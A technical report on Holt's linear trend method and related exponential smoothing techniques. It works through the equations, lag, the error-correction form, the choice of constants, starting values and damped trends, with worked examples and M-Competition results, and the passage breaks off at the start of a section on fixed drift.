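# Holt's linear trend method and known step changes in short-horizon forecasting

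## Smoothing a series: level, trend and forecast error

Holt's linear trend method forecasts a series of numbers, such as a product's monthly sales, from its past values alone. It keeps two running estimates. The level is where the series currently stands apart from noise, and the trend is how much the level changes per period. Each new observation corrects both. Many textbooks and software packages call the method double exponential smoothing. A well-known weakness is that part of a one-off jump enters the trend estimate as if it were faster growth. For example, when a price rise takes effect, sales revenue may jump and then keep growing as before, but later forecasts go wrong because the trend estimate has changed. The forecaster often knows the date of the price rise months ahead.

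A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, where yₜ is the observation in period t. The forecast origin is the period from which the forecast is made, normally the last one with data. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast, so a forecast for June with March as its origin has a horizon of 3. This report treats horizons of one to about six periods as short. The one-step error, eₜ, is the observation in period t minus the forecast for it from one period earlier, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

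Symbols differ from book to book. Gardner (2005), in his review *Exponential smoothing*, complains of "an appalling variety of notation" and writes S for the level and T for the trend, where others write ℓ and b.

### Simple exponential smoothing

The simplest member of the family has a level and no trend. Its forecast for every future period is just the current level, and its only rule is

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α·eₜ

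The new level is the old level plus a fixed share α of the latest error, where the smoothing constant α lies between 0 and 1. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, calls this the "error correction" form. Suppose the level is 100 and α is 0.5. An observation of 110 gives an error of 10 and a new level of 105. If the next observation is 103, the error is −2 and the level falls to 104.

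Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, interprets α as the share of each forecast error that the forecaster attributes to a real change in the level, with the rest treated as a one-time event. When α is 1, every error is treated as permanent and the forecast equals the last observation; when α is 0, the forecast never changes. The same fixed share applies to every error, whatever its cause, even when the forecaster knows that a jump is wholly permanent.

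The word "exponential" comes from the weights that the rule puts on old data. Since the forecast for period t is ℓₜ₋₁, the error is yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, and the rule becomes

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1−α)·ℓₜ₋₁

The same equation holds one period earlier, so ℓₜ₋₁ = α·yₜ₋₁ + (1−α)·ℓₜ₋₂. Put that in:

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + α(1−α)·yₜ₋₁ + (1−α)²·ℓₜ₋₂

Repeat the substitution back to the first observation and the result is

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + α(1−α)·yₜ₋₁ + α(1−α)²·yₜ₋₂ + … + (1−α)ᵗ·ℓ₀

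where ℓ₀ is the starting level. Each observation counts for 1−α times as much as the one after it. At α = 0.5 the weights run 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and after ten observations the starting level has a weight of about 0.001. At α = 0.1 it still has a weight of 0.35, so a careless starting value can spoil forecasts for a long time. The whole history of the series sits in one number, and that made the method attractive when storage was expensive.

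A small α also filters noise better. If the true level is constant and the noise in each observation has variance σ², the estimated level has variance σ²·α/(2−α), which is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The next observation adds its own noise, so the one-step error has variance 2σ²/(2−α), or about 1.05σ² at α = 0.1, 1.33σ² at 0.5 and 2σ² at 1. A forecaster would therefore want α close to zero for a series with a constant level.

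### Why it falls behind a growing series

The answer changes when the series grows. Suppose a series without noise rises by 2 every period, the level starts correctly at 100, and α is 0.5.

| Period | Observation | Forecast | One-step error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 2 | 101 |
| 2 | 104 | 101 | 3 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 106 | 102.5 | 3.5 | 104.25 |
| 4 | 108 | 104.25 | 3.75 | 106.125 |
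| 5 | 110 | 106.125 | 3.875 | 108.0625 |

The errors climb towards 4 and stay there. To see why, let growth be g per period. The level rises by α·e each period, while the series rises by g. As long as α·e is smaller than g, the gap widens; once α·e equals g, the level climbs at the same speed as the series and the gap stops changing. So the one-step error settles at

e = g/α

which is 2/0.5 = 4 in the example. The same figure follows from the weights. Nau computes the average age of the data in the forecast as 1/α periods, counting the newest observation as one period old. A forecast that rests on data 1/α periods old misses 1/α periods of growth. Longer horizons make matters worse, because the forecast is flat and the series keeps moving: at horizon h the error is g/α + (h−1)·g, or 14 at six periods ahead in the example.

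The formula still works reasonably well on less regular data. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, smooths ten points that rise unevenly from 6.4 to 22.4, with α at 0.3. Average growth is about 1.8 per period, so the formula gives a lag of about 6. The last four fitted values are below the data by 7.3, 3.7, 8.9 and 7.0.

Raising α shrinks the lag but cannot remove it. Even at α = 1, where the forecast is noisiest, it is a full period's growth behind. The University of Texas teaching page *Forecasting Theory* describes the same tradeoff and recommends an intermediate value. Nau also mentions adding a constant d to every forecast. If d equals the true growth per period, g, the lag disappears. Otherwise the error settles at (g−d)/α, so a constant of 2 in a series that has begun to grow by 3 leaves an error of 2 at α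 = 0.5. Because growth rates change, there is a case for estimating the trend separately and correcting it with each new observation, as Holt's method does.

Forecasters have reintroduced the lag by accident more than once. In 1965 W. M. Chow reported that a scheme which adjusted α automatically beat a fixed α on 68 of 69 series. Gardner (1983), in *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter*, found that Chow's trend formula omitted the term that adds the coming period's growth. Both the fixed and adjustable versions therefore forecast too low on any rising series, but the adjustable one could partly compensate by raising α. When Gardner reran the four surviving series with the correct formula, the adjustable scheme beat both fixed alternatives on only one. He acknowledged that four series cannot settle much about adaptive smoothing, but on one of them the correction cut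 the fixed version's mean squared error by almost half. In *Further Notes on Lagging Forecasts*, Gardner recalled citing some 23 errors in articles and textbooks that made forecasts from linear-trend models lag.

### Brown, Holt and Winters

Exponential smoothing began as a way of aiming depth charges. According to Gardner's 2005 review, the US Navy assigned Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst, to develop a model for tracking submarines in 1944. A mechanical device, the ball-disk integrator, used the location information to estimate the target's velocity and the angle by which a destroyer should lead it. Brown's model was essentially simple exponential smoothing of continuous data. In the early 1950s he extended it to discrete data and applied it to the demand for Navy spare parts. The Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems, largely because it needed much less stored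 data than moving averages. Brown presented the work at a conference in 1956 and described it in books published in 1959 and 1963. The International Institute of Forecasters' obituary, *Robert G Brown (1923−2013)* (2013), calls him "the father of exponential smoothing".

Charles C. Holt worked independently of Brown, also with Navy funding. His April 1957 report for the Office of Naval Research set out smoothing methods for series with no trend, an additive trend or a multiplicative trend, with or without seasonal patterns. Researchers cited the report for decades before the *International Journal of Forecasting* published it as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages* (Holt, 2004), beside a short appreciation, *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004).

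*Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (Winters, 1960) brought Holt's ideas to a wide public. Winters tested a method with level, trend and seasonal factors on sales of a cooking utensil, one colour and can size of paint, and cellars for prefabricated houses. He used the early part of each series to set starting values, then forecast the rest one period at a time. The standard deviation of the forecast errors was 479 for the utensil, against 512 for the better of two conventional methods, an average of the past year's sales with a seasonal correction. For paint it was 83.5 against 97.5, and for cellars 19.0 against 22.6.

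Those margins of 6 to 16 per cent somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because Winters chose the smoothing constants that gave the smallest errors on the same data he then used to score the forecasts. When he used one set of constants for all three products, smoothing still had smaller errors. But with one such set, which he also chose with hindsight, its lead on the utensil shrank to 507 against 512.

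Two remarks in Winters's paper matter more for jumps than the scores do. Winters observed that if a model has seasonal factors but no trend term, and sales are rising, the factors soon stop being purely seasonal. The twelve monthly factors add up to more than 12 because they have absorbed some of the growth. Any movement without its own term ends up in another term. He also noted that the system's only input is the item's sales history, and listed "price changes, advertising campaigns" among the things it excludes. He argued that a model of buyers' behaviour would have to be rebuilt for each application, which was hopeless for a firm with tens of thousands of products. Excluding these factors was sensible in 1960, but it means that an announced price rise affects the forecast only after it has shown up as an error.

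### Measuring forecast error

Comparisons of forecasts mainly use two measures of error. The squared error is e². Its average over many forecasts is the mean squared error, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is in the units of the series. The absolute percentage error, 100·|e|/|y|, is the size of the error as a percentage of the actual value. Its average is the MAPE.

A jump affects squared error and absolute percentage error very differently. Suppose a series has a level of 100 and a trend of 2, so that the forecast for the next period is 102, and a jump of 50 takes the observation to 152. The error is 50, the squared error 2,500 and the absolute percentage error 33 per cent. If the three previous errors were 2 each, the period of the jump accounts for 99.5 per cent of the total squared error. Nau advises using RMSE when a few big mistakes worry the forecaster more than many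 small ones. Forecasters usually choose smoothing constants by minimising squared one-step errors, so a single jump can also affect the choice of α.

A few series can dominate an RMSE calculated across many series. The M-Competition, held in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series, and Arnold Zellner later argued from its RMSE figures that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* reports that Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little influence. Percentage errors avoid this problem because they take scale into account: an error of 50 is 0.5% of sales of 10,000 but 50% of sales of 100.

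The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out that percentage errors become very large when actual values are near zero and are meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius temperature. They can also differ for misses of the same size. A forecast of 102 against an actual of 152 is 33 per cent off, while a forecast of 152 against an actual of 102 is 49 per cent off, though both miss by 50. After an upward jump in the series, the actual values are larger, so a miss of the same size gives a smaller percentage error.

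### Steps, pulses, ramps and changes of slope

A step is a lasting jump in the level that leaves the underlying rate of growth as it was. A pulse is a disturbance that affects one observation and then vanishes. A ramp is a step that arrives in instalments over several periods. A change of slope is a lasting change in the growth per period, with no jump in the level at all. Here is each of them in a series that would otherwise grow by 2, with the disturbance beginning in period 3:

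| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 98 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
| Step of 50 | 98 | 100 | 152 | 154 | 156 | 158 | 160 | 162 |
| Pulse of 50 | 98 | 100 | 152 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 |
| Ramp, 10 a period for five periods | 98 | 100 | 112 | 124 | 136 | 148 | 160 | 162 |
| Change of slope, from 2 to 12 | 98 | 100 | 112 | 124 | 136 | 148 | 160 | 172 |

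Statisticians write the first two as columns of zeros and ones. In Florida State University's lecture notes *Intervention Analysis*, the variable for a pulse is 1 in the period of the event and 0 everywhere else, while the variable for a step is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Multiplying the step variable by 50 and adding it to the undisturbed row gives the step row. The notes call the two an "additive outlier" and a "level shift", as does *User-defined outliers*, part of the manual for the seasonal adjustment program JDemetra+. JDemetra+ adds a "transitory change", whose effect fades over several periods. "Ramp" has more than one meaning. The table of regression effects in SAS's *The X13 Procedure* groups ramps with level shifts, which fits the meaning here, but SAS's *Using Predictor Variables* uses a "ramp" variable to model a change in trend that continues to the end of the data,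 and so into the forecasts.

The table also shows that different types of change can produce the same values at first. In period 3 the step and the pulse are both at 152, but the right forecast for period 4 is 154 for the step and 104 for the pulse. The ramp and the change of slope have the same values through period 7. Unless forecasters have read the price announcement, they have to wait until the values differ to know which row applies.

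## Holt's equations for level and trend

Holt's method updates its level and its trend with each new observation, through two weighted averages:

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1−α)·(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1−β)·bₜ₋₁

From period t, the forecast for h periods ahead is

ℓₜ + h·bₜ

The level equation averages the new observation with the forecast for it, which is the old level plus the old trend. The trend equation averages the latest change in the estimated level with the old trend. It uses the estimated level because growth can't be observed directly. The forecast is a straight line that starts at the current level and changes by the current trend each period.

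Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 2, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4, and the next observation is 105. The forecast for that period was 102, so the new level is 0.5×105 + 0.5×102 = 103.5. The level has risen by 3.5, so the new trend is 0.4×3.5 + 0.6×2 = 2.6. The forecast three periods ahead is 103.5 + 3×2.6 = 111.3.

### One error corrects both estimates

The one-step error is the observation minus the old level plus trend, so yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + eₜ. Put that into the level equation. The terms in ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ have weights α and 1−α, which add up to one, and what remains is

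ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + α·eₜ

The level has therefore risen by bₜ₋₁ + α·eₜ. Put that rise into the trend equation, and the old trend again has weights that add up to one:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβ·eₜ

In the example, the error is 3. The level becomes the expected 102 plus 1.5, or 103.5, and the trend becomes 2 + 0.2×3 = 2.6, both the same as before. Gardner notes that Brown and Holt originally used the averaging form, as many practitioners still do, and that the error form is simpler and gives equivalent forecasts.

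The error form also shows that the same error corrects both the level and the trend, and that the correction to the trend is always β times the correction to the level. An upward correction to the level therefore comes with an upward correction to the trend.

The two corrections add up in the forecast. Before the observation of 105 arrived, the forecast for the period that is now three ahead was 100 + 4×2 = 108. It is now 111.3, a revision of 3.3 after an error of only 3. In general, an error changes the forecast for h periods ahead by

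(α + h·αβ)·e

With these constants, the forecast changes by 0.7 of the error at one period ahead, 0.9 at two, 1.1 at three and 1.7 at six. From the third period on, the change is larger than the error.

Sources define β differently, so readers comparing formulas need to check what it multiplies. In its error form, OTexts uses β for the product written αβ here, so the example's β of 0.4 would be 0.2 there. In *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, Chatfield (1978) warns of a more confusing difference, in which another author's constants are each one minus his own, so a constant of 0.8 in one paper is 0.2 in the other.

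### Why the forecasts stop lagging

This example reuses the noiseless series that rises by 2 each period, on which the errors of simple smoothing grew towards 4. Holt's method starts with a level of 100 and a trend of 0, as if the forecaster did not know the series was growing.

| Period | Observation | Error, simple smoothing | Error, Holt | Holt's trend after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
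| 2 | 104 | 3 | 2.60 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 106 | 3.5 | 2.38 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 108 | 3.75 | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 110 | 3.88 | 1.14 | 1.98 |
| 6 | 112 | 3.94 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
| 7 | 114 | 3.97 | 0.19 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 116 | 3.98 | −0.04 | 2.13 |

The trend changes by αβ·e every period, so it settles only when the error is zero, and by then it equals the true growth. It overshoots slightly first. By period 6 the trend is already above 2, but the level is still a little below the series, so the errors are still positive and push the trend up to 2.14. Small negative errors then bring it back down.

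### How α and β divide an error

An observation 3 above its forecast may come from a lasting rise in the level, from faster growth or from noise. A single error isn't enough to tell which, and the equations adjust the level and the trend by fixed fractions of the error whatever its cause. Level and trend are separate only in the sense that the method keeps a running estimate of each.

Different constants can divide the same error differently between level and trend and still give the same forecast for the next period. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, the observation of 105 gives a level of 104.1 and leaves the trend at 2, so the next forecast is 106.1. The original constants give a level of 103.5 and a trend of 2.6, so their next forecast is also 106.1. Six periods ahead, the two forecasts are 116.1 and 119.1. The next observation will give the same error for both pairs of constants, and their one-step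 forecasts will start to differ only in the period after that. A long series shows which pair works better on average, but not how the latest error should be divided.

The table below shows the effect of β with α fixed at 0.5. The first two rows continue the example with the error of 3. The third gives the number of periods before the trend estimate reflects at least half of a lasting change in growth, in a series without noise. The last row gives the standard deviation of the trend estimate when growth is steady and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

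| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend after the error | 2.15 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Forecast six periods ahead | 116.4 | 119.1 | 124.5 |
| Periods to take in half of a change in growth | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the trend from noise | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6.3 |

At β = 1 the old trend drops out of the equation and the trend is the latest change in the level, so it reflects a real change in growth at once. But if the true growth is 2, an estimate that varies by 6.3 will often have the wrong sign, and a forecast six periods ahead multiplies the error by six. At β = 0 the trend stays at its starting value, which is the same as adding a constant to every simple-smoothing forecast. A low β suits a series whose growth rarely changes, and a high β suits a series with little noise.

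### Brown's version with one constant

Brown dealt with the lag by smoothing twice. He first smoothed the data in the ordinary way, then smoothed the result again with the same α. On a series that grows by g each period, the once-smoothed value ends up g·(1−α)/α below the latest observation, and the twice-smoothed value ends up the same distance below the once-smoothed one. The forecaster can see the second gap and use it to correct for the first. Call the two smoothed values S′ and S″. Then

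level = S′ + (S′ − S″)

trend = (S′ − S″)·α/(1−α)

If a series grows by 2 per period, α = 0.5 and the latest observation is 110, S′ settles at 108 and S″ at 106. The level is 108 + 2 = 110 and the trend is 2, both correct.

This is the procedure that gave double exponential smoothing its name. *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter* shows that Brown's versions of 1959 and 1963 both reduce to the error form of the previous pages, with different weights:

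ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + α(2−α)·eₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α²·eₜ

Brown's method is therefore Holt's with both constants determined by a single constant, α. The same paper recommends an α of 0.1 to 0.2, which adjusts the level by 19 to 36 per cent of each error and the trend by 1 to 4 per cent. To adjust the level by half of each error, a forecaster needs a Brown constant of about 0.29, which fixes the trend weight at 0.086. This is equivalent to a β of about 0.17 in Holt's method, so Brown's method cannot reproduce Holt's with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

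Tying the level and trend constants together makes Brown's forecast for a long series the straight line that best fits all the past data when each squared error counts for 1−α times as much as the one after it. Gardner adds that a single constant is an advantage in large inventory systems. But a forecaster who wants the level to respond quickly must also accept a trend that responds quickly.

Brown's method can look different from this in software manuals. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* lists the method's error weights as α and α² because SAS reports the once-smoothed value S′ as the level. That level is too low for a growing series, so SAS compensates in the forecast by adding the trend divided by α instead of the trend alone, which gives the same forecasts.

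### Models under which the method is best

Holt's equations are a rule for making forecasts, whereas a statistical model describes how the data arise, including the noise, and so lets us ask whether any other rule could do better. For decades exponential smoothing lacked a full set of such models. Gardner recalls that in 1985 many people thought forecasters should disregard exponential smoothing because it was either a special case of other models or an ad hoc procedure. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, date the modern framework to two papers, published in 1997 and 2002.

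The framework's models are called state-space models, because unobserved quantities, or states, lie behind the data. For Holt's method the states are the level and the trend:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + α·εₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβ·εₜ

Here εₜ is random noise with a mean of zero, independent from one period to the next. The lower two lines are Holt's error form with ε in place of e. Because the same ε appears in all three lines, statisticians call this a single-source-of-error model. If a series follows this model and the forecaster has the right constants and starting values, the forecast error in each period is exactly ε. Past data cannot predict this error, so no other rule can have a smaller mean squared error.

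The condition is strict because every shock in such a series must permanently add a fraction α of its size to the level and a fraction αβ to the growth rate. A price rise that raises sales revenue once without changing its growth rate does not fit this pattern.

Permanent shocks also make forecast uncertainty grow quickly with the horizon. A shock of 1 changes the value j periods later by α + j·αβ, so errors at longer horizons combine several shocks with growing weights. By the variance formula that SAS gives, the standard deviation of six-step forecast errors is about 2.7 times that of one-step errors when α is 0.5 and β is 0.4, and about 1.8 times when β is 0.1 with the same α.

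Older models have a separate source of noise for each part of the series. For simple smoothing, one kind of shock affects only the current observation and another permanently changes the level. Gardner reports that the best α depends on the ratio of the two variances, and is higher when the level shocks are larger relative to the observation noise. The versions with a trend follow the same idea but are more complicated.

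The other standard description is an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, ARIMA(0,2,2). ARIMA models explain a series through its own past values, its differences and past errors. The three numbers mean that this model uses no past values, two rounds of differencing and two past errors. Differencing once gives the changes in a series, and differencing twice gives the changes in those changes. For 100, 102, 107, the changes are 2 and 5, and the second difference is 3.

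To get from Holt's method to this model, write yₜ as ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + eₜ, do the same for yₜ₋₁, and subtract. The error form gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = bₜ₋₂ + eₜ − (1−α−αβ)·eₜ₋₁

Now subtract the same equation one period earlier. The two trends differ by αβ·eₜ₋₂, and the result is

(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) = eₜ − (2−α−αβ)·eₜ₋₁ + (1−α)·eₜ₋₂

With the example's constants, the two coefficients are 1.3 and 0.5. The relation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any series. When the errors are white noise, it becomes the ARIMA(0,2,2) model, and Gardner and McKenzie (1985) explain in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* that Holt's forecasts then have the minimum mean squared error.

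Successive forecast errors are often correlated. Chatfield applied the Holt-Winters method, which is Holt's method with seasonal factors, to six monthly series and the non-seasonal version to a seventh. In five of the seven, the correlation between successive errors was between 0.24 and 0.42. For these five, he added a fixed share of the latest error to the next forecast. Over the later part of the data, this cut the mean squared error by an average of 23 per cent on four of the series and raised it by 2 per cent on the fifth. He had picked the seven because more elaborate models had beaten smoothing on them by a wide margin, so the gains would probably be smaller elsewhere. The correction also shrinks quickly as the horizon grows.

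### Choosing the constants

A forecaster runs the method through the history of the series with many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the smallest sum of squared one-step errors. Chatfield left the first two or three years out of the sum, as a run-in period in which the starting values still have a strong influence. His best values ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 for α and from 0.03 to 0.20 for β. An earlier author had given 0.2 and 0.1 as typical. Chatfield concluded that forecasters should always estimate the constants rather than guess them.

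Gardner agrees that there is no longer any excuse for arbitrary constants. He warns that the sum of squared errors can have several local minima, so a search should start from more than one place. He also reports that refitting the constants at every forecast origin was more accurate than fitting them once on 261 telecommunications series. It is unclear whether this holds for less well-behaved data.

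Makridakis and Hibon (1991) compared five fitting criteria, including squared error, on the 1,001 series of the M-Competition. For Holt's method, squared error was generally the best and the median error the worst. With the same starting values, the average percentage error over all horizons was 19.6 for squared error and 27.6 for the median error. Gardner points out that such averages come from automatic forecasting of many series and may not apply to a single series with large outliers, for which he would also try the mean absolute error.

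Constants fitted to one-step errors can perform poorly at longer horizons. If two pairs of constants have the same value of α + αβ, their one-period forecasts respond equally to the latest error and may have similar accuracy, but their six-period forecasts can differ widely.

Most software restricts α and β to values between 0 and 1, although the method works over a wider range. The limits follow from the ARIMA equation. On a perfectly straight series the second differences are zero, so with the example's constants each error is 1.3 times the previous error minus 0.5 times the one before that. The table of Holt's errors above follows this rule: 1.3×2.60 − 0.5×2 = 2.38. The errors die out as long as

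0 < α < 2 and 0 < β < 4/α − 2

At α = 0.5, β can be anything up to 6. The method is stable for every pair strictly between 0 and 1. Outside the limits, each correction is so large that it creates a bigger error than the one it corrects. With α = 1.5 and β = 1, a starting level that is too low by 1 leads to errors of 1, −2, 2.5, −3.5 and 4.75 on a series with no noise.

Values of α above 1 are occasionally useful. One of Chatfield's series was the monthly yield on short-term government securities, where a rise in one month tended to be followed by another in the next. The best constant for simple smoothing was 1.36, so the forecast went past the latest observation in the direction the series had just moved. Its mean squared error was 31 per cent below that of the standard method with α between 0 and 1.

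### Starting values

The equations need a level and a trend before the first observation. One common choice is to fit a straight line to the data by regression and use its intercept and slope. Another is backcasting, in which the forecaster runs the method through the series in reverse and bases the starting values on the final level and trend. A simpler option is to set the level to the first observation and the trend to the difference between the first two observations, or to set both to zero.

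Poor starting values cause the largest errors when the smoothing constants are small. In the noiseless series that grows by 2, starting the trend at zero gives errors of at most 2.6 with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. With both constants at 0.1, the errors grow for twelve periods to about 11, then begin to shrink.

Gardner and McKenzie compared two ways of setting the initial level and trend on the M-Competition series, backcasting and a regression line. The competition's organisers had used backcasting, which frequently produced negative initial forecasts and distorted the fitting of the smoothing constants. The average percentage error one period ahead was 8.7 with either method. At six periods it was 19.7 with regression and 21.6 with backcasting, and at eighteen it was 24.8 against 48.3.

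Makridakis and Hibon later tested seven ways of setting the starting level and trend on the same series and found a similar pattern. With smoothing constants chosen to minimise squared error, the best start gave average percentage errors of 8.6 one period ahead and 19.4 six periods ahead, compared with 8.8 and 22.1 for the worst, and the gap was larger at longer horizons. Oddly, the best start set both level and trend to zero. They explain that very large early errors force the estimates towards the data quickly. The worst start used the first observation as the level and the first change as the trend, which puts the noise of two data points straight into the trend.

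The starting trend can also affect the fitted β. When Chatfield switched from a starting trend based on the first two years' growth to one of zero, the best β fell from 0.2 to zero for the securities yields and rose from 0.1 to 0.2 for Canadian manufacturing employment. State-space software avoids some of this dependence by estimating the starting values together with the smoothing constants.

### Formulas that lagged for twenty years

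Chow left the trend out of the one-step forecast, which is an easy mistake to make because in simple smoothing the level is the forecast. Gardner (1984), in *The Strange Case of the Lagging Forecasts*, traced faulty versions of smoothing models in the literature back to 1965, the year of Chow's paper.

At first Gardner knew of only one faulty model in use, in a statistics program for the IBM PC. A year later he reported a much larger case, which he had found in notes from a 1984 conference on inventory management. A distribution company with more than 500,000 items had used double exponential smoothing with the trend missing from the one-step forecast. For several years the company had used this model to produce quarterly forecasts for its entire inventory, and most of the items had trends. Nobody had noticed the error, apparently because the company had no formal system for monitoring the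 forecasts.

The mistake is easy to detect. On a straight line that rises by 2 each period, a correct program's errors shrink to zero, as in the table above. If a program updates the level and trend correctly but leaves the trend out of the forecast, its error settles at 2.

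## Damped trends and accuracy at short horizons

Holt's method adds the full trend in every future period. With a level of 100 and a trend of 2, its forecasts reach 112 six periods ahead and 136 eighteen periods ahead, but few series grow that steadily for that long. In the M-Competition of 1982, every method became much less accurate beyond a few periods, and methods with a linear trend typically overshot the data. Gardner and McKenzie noted that Lewandowski's FORSYS, a proprietary system, was one of the best at long horizons. It reduced its trends as the horizon lengthened, and did so faster for noisier series. Gardner and McKenzie built a similar idea into Holt's method by adding one constant.

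### How damping works

The new constant is φ (phi), normally between 0 and 1. Each future period adds φ times the growth of the one before, so the first adds φ·b, the second φ²·b, and the forecast for h periods ahead is

ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)·bₜ

The old trend also shrinks by φ wherever it appears in the updating equations:

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1−α)·(ℓₜ₋₁ + φ·bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β·(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1−β)·φ·bₜ₋₁

In error form, the level becomes ℓₜ₋₁ + φ·bₜ₋₁ + α·eₜ and the trend becomes φ·bₜ₋₁ + αβ·eₜ.

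To find where the forecasts level off, call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by φ raises every power by one, so S − φS leaves only the first term and the new last one, φ − φʰ⁺¹. Therefore

S = φ·(1−φʰ)/(1−φ)

As the horizon grows, φʰ shrinks to zero and the forecast approaches

ℓₜ + bₜ·φ/(1−φ)

When the damping parameter φ is 0.9, φ/(1 − φ) is 9, so forecasts that start from a level of 100 and a trend of 2 rise towards a limit of 100 + 2 × 9 = 118.

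| Periods ahead | φ = 0 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101.6 | 101.8 | 102 |
| 3 | 100 | 103.9 | 104.9 | 106 |
| 6 | 100 | 105.9 | 108.4 | 112 |
| 18 | 100 | 107.9 | 115.3 | 136 |
| Limit | 100 | 108 | 118 | none |

At φ = 0 the trend drops out of every equation, which leaves simple exponential smoothing. At φ = 1 every power of φ is 1, so the powers sum to h and the method is Holt's. When φ is above 1, growth accelerates from period to period, which Gardner and McKenzie consider risky in an automatic system.

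Damping brings back some of the lag that Holt's method removed. Suppose a series without noise grows by g per period and the error has settled at a constant value. The trend has then stopped changing, so b = φ·b + αβ·e, and the level must rise by g, so g = φ·b + α·e. Solving the two equations gives

e = g·(1−φ) / (α·(1−φ+φβ))

With g = 2, α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and φ = 0.9, the error settles at 0.87, compared with 4 for simple smoothing and 0 for Holt's method. A φ close to 1 therefore suits steady growth, and a lower φ suits intermittent growth. The forecaster normally fits φ to the data along with α and β.

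Programs differ on when damping starts. Gardner notes that a widely used state-space version adds the full trend in the first future period and starts damping in the second, and he sees no statistical reason for this choice. In error-correction form, the two versions give identical forecasts if one has a trend weight of αβ and the other φ·αβ, with the starting trend scaled in the same way. One program's trend is then φ times the other's, so it is unwise to copy constants between them.

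### Gardner and McKenzie's test

Gardner and McKenzie ran the damped and linear versions on the 1,001 series of the M-Competition (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly). They held back the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and forecast them all from a single fixed origin. They removed seasonal patterns with the competition's seasonal factors, then chose the constants that gave the smallest mean squared one-step error in the earlier data. Both versions started from a regression line, so the linear version's figures are those quoted earlier for that starting method.

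| Periods ahead | Mean % error, damped | Mean % error, linear | Median % error, damped | Median % error, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

Errors are lower at twelve periods than at six because only monthly series extend past eight. At eighteen months, damping cut the mean error by an eighth. At two periods, the mean errors of the two methods differed by 0.1 of a percentage point, and at six the linear trend had a slightly lower median error. Each series contributes one forecast per horizon and there are no significance tests, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

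The gains also depended on the kind of data. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The fitted φ was below 1 for only about a fifth of the yearly series, and the two versions were about equally accurate on yearly data. Trends in the quarterly and monthly series were far more erratic. Damping was used for more than 70 per cent of those series and reduced their errors.

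The short-horizon gaps are small because, one period ahead, the linear and damped forecasts from the same level and trend differ by only (1−φ)·b. In the example with φ = 0.9, the difference is 0.2 at one period, 3.6 at six and 20.7 at eighteen. The choice between a linear and a damped trend therefore matters little one or two periods ahead, as long as no jump has occurred. After a jump, the estimated trend can be many times too large, and damping limits how much of that distortion reaches the forecast.

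Some current systems switch between linear and damped trends depending on the horizon. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a forecasting system of several AI agents. In its study of housing data, the system uses Holt's linear trend for forecasts four weeks ahead and a damped trend for eight and thirteen weeks. In 2005, Gardner found that a damped trend applied to every series was still difficult to beat.

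### Fixed drift and the Theta method

Another way to keep errors from disturbing the trend is to hold it constant. Smoothing with drift does this by setting β = 0 in Holt's method, so the forecast is ℓₜ + h·d, where d is the constant trend. A jump can then move the level but not the growth rate, unless the forecaster re-estimates d from data that include the jump.

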